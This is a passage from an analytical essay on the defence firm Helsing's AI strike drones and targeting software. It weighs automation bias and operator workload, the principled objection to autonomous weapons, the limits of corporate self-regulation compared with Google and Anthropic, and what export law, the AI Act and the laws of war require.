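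There is also evidence that soldiers don't simply obey computers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". But these participants were getting moral advice, while the HX-2's software identifies objects, and someone who rejects a computer's moral advice could still trust it to do that. People are also bad at reporting their own automation bias, since someone who has stopped checking a computer's output rarely notices.

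The design of the screen may reduce operators' reliance on wrong AI advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matching faces performed much worse when they received wrong AI predictions. It also cites early evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing the AI's answer. Helsing could show the operator the drone's camera picture and ask what is in it before showing the AI's label. The Overtrust experiments suggest that this would reduce the reliance but not eliminate it, and it would take a few more seconds.

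Helsing's ethics statement, *Dedication To Mission*, lists influences on how well people scrutinise AI, and several of them make the company's own products harder to scrutinise. One is how reliable the AI seems. Ukrinform reports Helsing's claim that the HX-2 can find the same target again with 99.9% accuracy. A figure like that encourages an operator to relax, although it measures only whether the drone has returned to the same object, not whether the object was a legitimate target.

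The larger concern is workload, which Helsing has correctly identified as a threat to human judgement. The systems it sells could increase that workload. Its Altra software lets one operator control dozens of HX drones as a swarm. When Helsing announced a partnership with the software firm Systematic in 2025, Scherf said the aim was "less operators and more drones", according to Janes. A spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that Systematic's part of the system could deliver a decision within three to six seconds, depending on the user.

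Helsing could answer that automation removes other work, so the operator can concentrate on the decision. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the related point that requiring human control can add to the load on people under stress and so cause accidents. That is a good argument for automating the flying, but a weaker one for giving the same person more attacks to approve.

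At present an HX-2 crew has plenty of time. The soldiers DW visited chose the day for its weather, waited hours for an order and then flew a single drone, which had to abort because of clouds. A pilot with that much time can examine the target properly and can reasonably be held responsible for the decision. If one person supervised thirty drones, with a few seconds to confirm the target for each, that confirmation would be a much weaker reason to hold them responsible.

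Palantir's Maven, the American system that Clarity is meant to compete with, gives an idea of how quickly armies may want to approve targets. Schwarz and Renic, two critics of autonomous weapons, cite an account of users having to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a rhythm of "Accept, Accept, Accept".

### The objection in principle

Schwarz and Renic would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In their 2025 essay in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, they argue that only people can understand the moral meaning of killing. A machine has no idea of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death, so nobody should let it decide whether to kill. They add that the laws of war were written for human beings, who are fallible but can judge and take responsibility.

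They are replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who thinks people are the weak point because soldiers are overconfident, stereotype others, and see what they expect to see. Heller argues that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, forbidding them on principle would lead to more civilian deaths. He also points out that a person still programs the weapon and decides what kinds of target it will attack.

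Schwarz and Renic answer that choosing a category of target in advance differs from deciding to kill in the moment, because the programmer cannot know whom the weapon will find. They also doubt that the machines are as good as Heller supposes. His figure of nearly 95% certainty in recognising weapons came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed guns in places like shopping malls.

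Heller's point about civilians is hard to dismiss. If the machines really were better at sparing civilians, a ban would protect a principle by putting people at greater risk without their consent. But it is far from certain that they are, and a company's figures from a quiet test site are weak evidence of how the machines would perform on a battlefield full of smoke and decoys.

The objection barely applies to an HX-2 strike that an attentive operator has confirmed. A person has looked at the target and decided to destroy it, and the software that steers the last few seconds does much the same job as the guidance in an ordinary missile. The objection applies more strongly when approval has become automatic, since human judgement is then missing. It applies fully to the drones that Brünjes thought a war with Russia or China might require. He argued that a democracy shouldn't accept defeat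 to avoid using them, which is consistent with there being something morally wrong with letting a machine decide.

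## Can a defence company police its own principles?

Helsing writes its own rules on customers and human approval, decides how they apply in each case and can change them at any time. Critics of such self-regulation have mostly written about defence ministries or the arms industry as a whole. Most of their arguments also apply to Helsing, although a few are unfair to it.

### Nobody outside can check

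The complaint that applies most directly to Helsing is secrecy. The company has not published its customer guidelines or decisions, so an outsider can't tell whether it applies strict rules or has none.

*Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024), a review funded by Britain's defence ministry, describes accountability as a duty to explain oneself to an outside authority. It quotes the political scientist Charles Raab, who wrote that an organisation that "simply marks its own homework" cannot validly claim to be trustworthy. By that standard, Helsing's ethics workshops do little to show that the company is trustworthy, because all the participants work for Helsing.

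Helsing could reply that some secrecy is unavoidable. Publishing a refusal might embarrass a friendly government, and details of how a drone recognises a tank would help Russia disguise its tanks. Blanchard and colleagues accept that defence organisations must keep some things secret, but suggest that these organisations disclose how they decide what to withhold. They also list cheaper alternatives to a full external audit, such as independent members on an ethics board, published case studies and annual transparency reports. Helsing could manage most of these, and it could list the factors it weighs for countries in the middle of the Democracy Index without revealing anything of military use.

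Internal auditors know the system better and see more of it than outsiders do, which is a reason to use them alongside external auditors, not in place of them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, tells officials to treat a supplier's refusal of outside audits as "a red flag" unless the supplier has a very good reason. Blanchard and colleagues would extend this to ethics audits. It is not publicly known whether any customer has asked Helsing for one.

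### The people who apply the rules profit from sales

Helsing's founders have the final say on which countries may buy, according to Contrary Research, and each sale makes their company more valuable. Every arms manufacturer has the same conflict of interest. Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* (2023) treats profit-driven innovation as a risk across the industry. Its example is the American software company Palantir, which claims never to have done business in Russia but is under no obligation to stay out.

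Chatham House also reports the industry's reply that companies are constrained by laws, policies and reputation as well as by shareholders' wishes. Reputation is probably the weakest of these constraints for Helsing. Consumers don't buy strike drones, so they can't boycott them, and the musicians who objected to Helsing left Spotify instead. But Helsing needs to hire engineers, and ministers have to defend its contracts in parliament, so a scandal would still do it some harm.

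Founders who control their company can turn down money that ordinary shareholders would want, which may be why Helsing has a rule on customers at all. But they can also drop a rule without asking anyone. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company when Google gave up its pledge not to build weapons. Founders also retire and sell their shares. To bind their successors, a company could write its rule into its articles of association and require a large majority to change it. Helsing is not publicly known to have done this.

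### Principles leave the hard choices open

Publishing the principles would not settle how to apply them. Blanchard and colleagues compare AI principles to constitutional ones, which are so broad that two can conflict in a particular case without the text showing which should prevail. They found that American defence guidance leaves such conflicts to developers and operators, who may have no training in ethics. They also cite an experiment in which software engineering students and professional developers who had read a code of ethics gave much the same answers as those who had not.

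Helsing faces choices like this in its own products. If a drone must get permission again after smoke has hidden its target, the operator has more control but the drone will miss more tanks. The principle that people are responsible for lethal decisions does not specify how many missed tanks an engineer should accept. To Helsing's credit, its workshops on particular cases are closer to what Blanchard and colleagues recommend than another list of values would be.

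Some of the responsibility for a strike also lies with people who made decisions long before it. Clarity prepares enemy positions for attack with whichever weapon suits them, according to *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026). Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a position and whether nearby houses change which weapon is suitable. The operator works from those decisions and may not know that anyone made them.

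Antoine Bordes, Helsing's chief scientist, told students at the École Polytechnique that AI is "merely an aid" and that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands". A company could follow that principle in every strike and still control most of what the person making the decision could see.

Helsing makes many of these choices before any government is involved because, Ukrinform reports, it funds its own research without waiting for contracts. The buyer can still test the finished product and demand changes, but a country under attack cannot easily wait for a better-designed screen.

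### Should elected governments decide instead?

The best reply to these criticisms is that they expect too much of a company. Nobody elected Reil, Scherf or Köhler, and many people would be alarmed if three founders could overrule a parliament on national defence. On this view, a supplier should obey the law and leave the ethics to its customer. Chatham House points out that democratic states, as the main buyers of military AI, have a duty to protect people's rights. It wants better democratic oversight of defence spending, and reports calls to use procurement to hold suppliers to account.

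This argument about who should have the last word is persuasive, but a government can only oversee software it can examine. Helsing recently gave Germany a chance to examine its software.

On 4 November 2026 Germany's military procurement office announced that Helsing had delivered the source code of MissionOSBw. CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026) carries the office's press text. MissionOSBw connects uncrewed combat aircraft with their sensors and with add-on modules for tasks such as radar or autonomous flight. It is the core of a research project worth more than €220 million, which parliament's budget committee approved in July and which also includes two experimental aircraft and two ground control stations. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) reports that this was the software's first release and that Helsing is developing it with other German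 companies.

The German state now holds the code and may use, adapt and develop it for future weapons. This allows more outside scrutiny than most buyers of military software get. Officials with the right skills can read the code to see how the system passes an order from the ground to an aircraft, instead of relying on Helsing's description. They can also hire another company to change the code.

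The scrutiny covers only a small part of Helsing's business, though. The press text does not mention the HX-2. The software is "government open source", which means that only the government, not the public, has the code. Source code also gives little indication of how a trained recognition model will behave, because that depends on the training data and has to be tested on examples. Since companies can develop the autonomy modules separately, the procurement office could know MissionOSBw thoroughly and still know little about the module that picks out targets.

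The office describes the handover as a way to reduce dependence on individual manufacturers, which is different from checking their ethics. The handover could even weaken Helsing's promise of human control. If the software requires a person to approve an attack, the armed forces can now remove that step without Helsing's agreement. That fits Helsing's stated wish to give democracies control over ethical choices, but Helsing can no longer guarantee how the armed forces will use the software.

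### Google's pledge on weapons

Google is the obvious example of a company that reversed its own principles. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles, which included a list of things it would not build, such as weapons. In February 2025 it deleted the list, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead the development of AI. Helsing was founded on much the same argument.

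Google has since taken on more military work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks.

Google's Pentagon deal is a good test of the reply that staff can always leave. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the company's research laboratory DeepMind, describes trying to stop the deal. He lobbied senior colleagues and drafted a framework that the company never evaluated. Managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and then it quietly signed. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, maintained that the company's principles "haven't changed".

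Turner was not alone. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over DeepMind's military work. Staff protest worked in 2018, when thousands joined in and the contract was small, but in 2026 it did not stop the agreement. Resignations do at least inform the public, since people who have left can describe what happened.

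Helsing's employees all chose to work for a weapons company, so few will resign because it makes weapons. But they might well resign over a sale to a dictatorship if they heard about it.

Google's reversal shows that managers can drop a clear public promise when they no longer want it, without outside approval. It is weaker evidence about what Helsing will do, because Google's ban on weapons closed off a new line of business, while Helsing's promise about democracies helps it win contracts and recruit staff. Dropping that promise would hurt the business. But Helsing's ethics page is worded so loosely that the company could change its practice without editing the page.

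### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better comparison, because Anthropic refused to give way. It was supplying its Claude models to the American armed forces on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

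Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings that spring were mixed. Turner, who regards the Pentagon's conduct as intimidation, writes that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google still signed its own deal with the Pentagon later.

A company can keep to a limit under heavy government pressure, at least for a time. Anthropic could do so partly because the limit was in its terms of use, where the customer had to deal with it. It is not publicly known whether Helsing's contracts contain anything similar.

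Anthropic could also afford to lose the work, since most of its revenue comes from businesses and other civilian customers. Helsing sells to armed forces and the companies that equip them. If the German defence ministry insisted on a drone that attacks without human approval, Helsing would risk losing its most important customer if it refused.

Anthropic's limit was also not absolute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. Brünjes's remarks on a larger war similarly leave Helsing room to relax its current limit.

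The case also makes it harder to argue that elected governments should simply decide. The Pentagon, which answers to an elected president, used that argument. Those who sided with Anthropic presumably thought that a company may refuse a democracy's request to supply something. People who want Helsing to stand up to its customers must accept the same principle even when they dislike the company's reasons.

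### What the law requires

No binding rule contains either of Helsing's two promises. The law partly overlaps with the promise of human control, but hardly at all with the promise to sell only to democracies. This is because export licensing is the only law that restricts Helsing's choice of customers, and its criteria do not include democracy.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in its preamble is that international law is a better framework for regulating AI used in lethal force. The Act therefore requires the makers of high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias, but it places no such duty on the makers of a targeting platform. If Helsing sold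 similar software to the police, the military exemption would not cover that software.

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it turns out not to be. These duties support the purpose of Helsing's promise to keep humans responsible for lethal decisions, but they do not require a person to approve each target. They also fall mainly on armies and their commanders, so a supplier can meet its own legal duties and still sell a drone that makes careful checking difficult.

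Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions comes closest to regulating the product. It requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Germany, Ukraine, Estonia and Japan are parties to the protocol. A serious review would look at how often the drone misidentifies objects and what it does when the radio link fails.

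But states review their own weapons and rarely publish the results, so a sceptic could say that their reviews aren't independent either. Frequent software updates make these reviews harder, because Article 36 gives no guidance on when an update makes an old weapon a new one. An update that removed the need for approval would surely count. A slightly different recognition model might not, although it could change which objects the drone attacks.

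German policy on autonomous weapons is looser than Helsing's promise. Successive governments have rejected lethal weapons that are entirely beyond human control, and at the United Nations, Germany and France have proposed banning such weapons and regulating other autonomous weapons. A drone that attacks unless a supervisor stops it is not entirely beyond human control, so this policy would allow it, but Helsing's promise that a person approves each strike would rule it out. A new government could also change the policy, although it would have to defend the change in parliament.

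Other governments have made even weaker political commitments. By November 2023, 45 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI, which stresses human accountability and compliance with humanitarian law. According to Taylor Wessing's *Ethics and regulation of AI in defence technology*, the Trump administration has since disavowed it as a burden on innovation. Britain, where Helsing has a factory for underwater gliders, relies on principles rather than a specific law.

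A treaty would be harder to abandon than a company's own principles, but none on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a result, and Russia has long opposed binding rules. The UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in December 2024, but it cannot impose a treaty. Even if states agree on a text, each is bound only after ratifying it, which usually takes years.

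The experts' working text of 2025 covers weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. An HX-2 that waits for its operator's approval would probably fall outside that definition. The text would cover a version that attacked without approval, but not necessarily ban it. It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others. Helsing's promise that a person approves each attack is therefore stricter than the treaty those experts were drafting.
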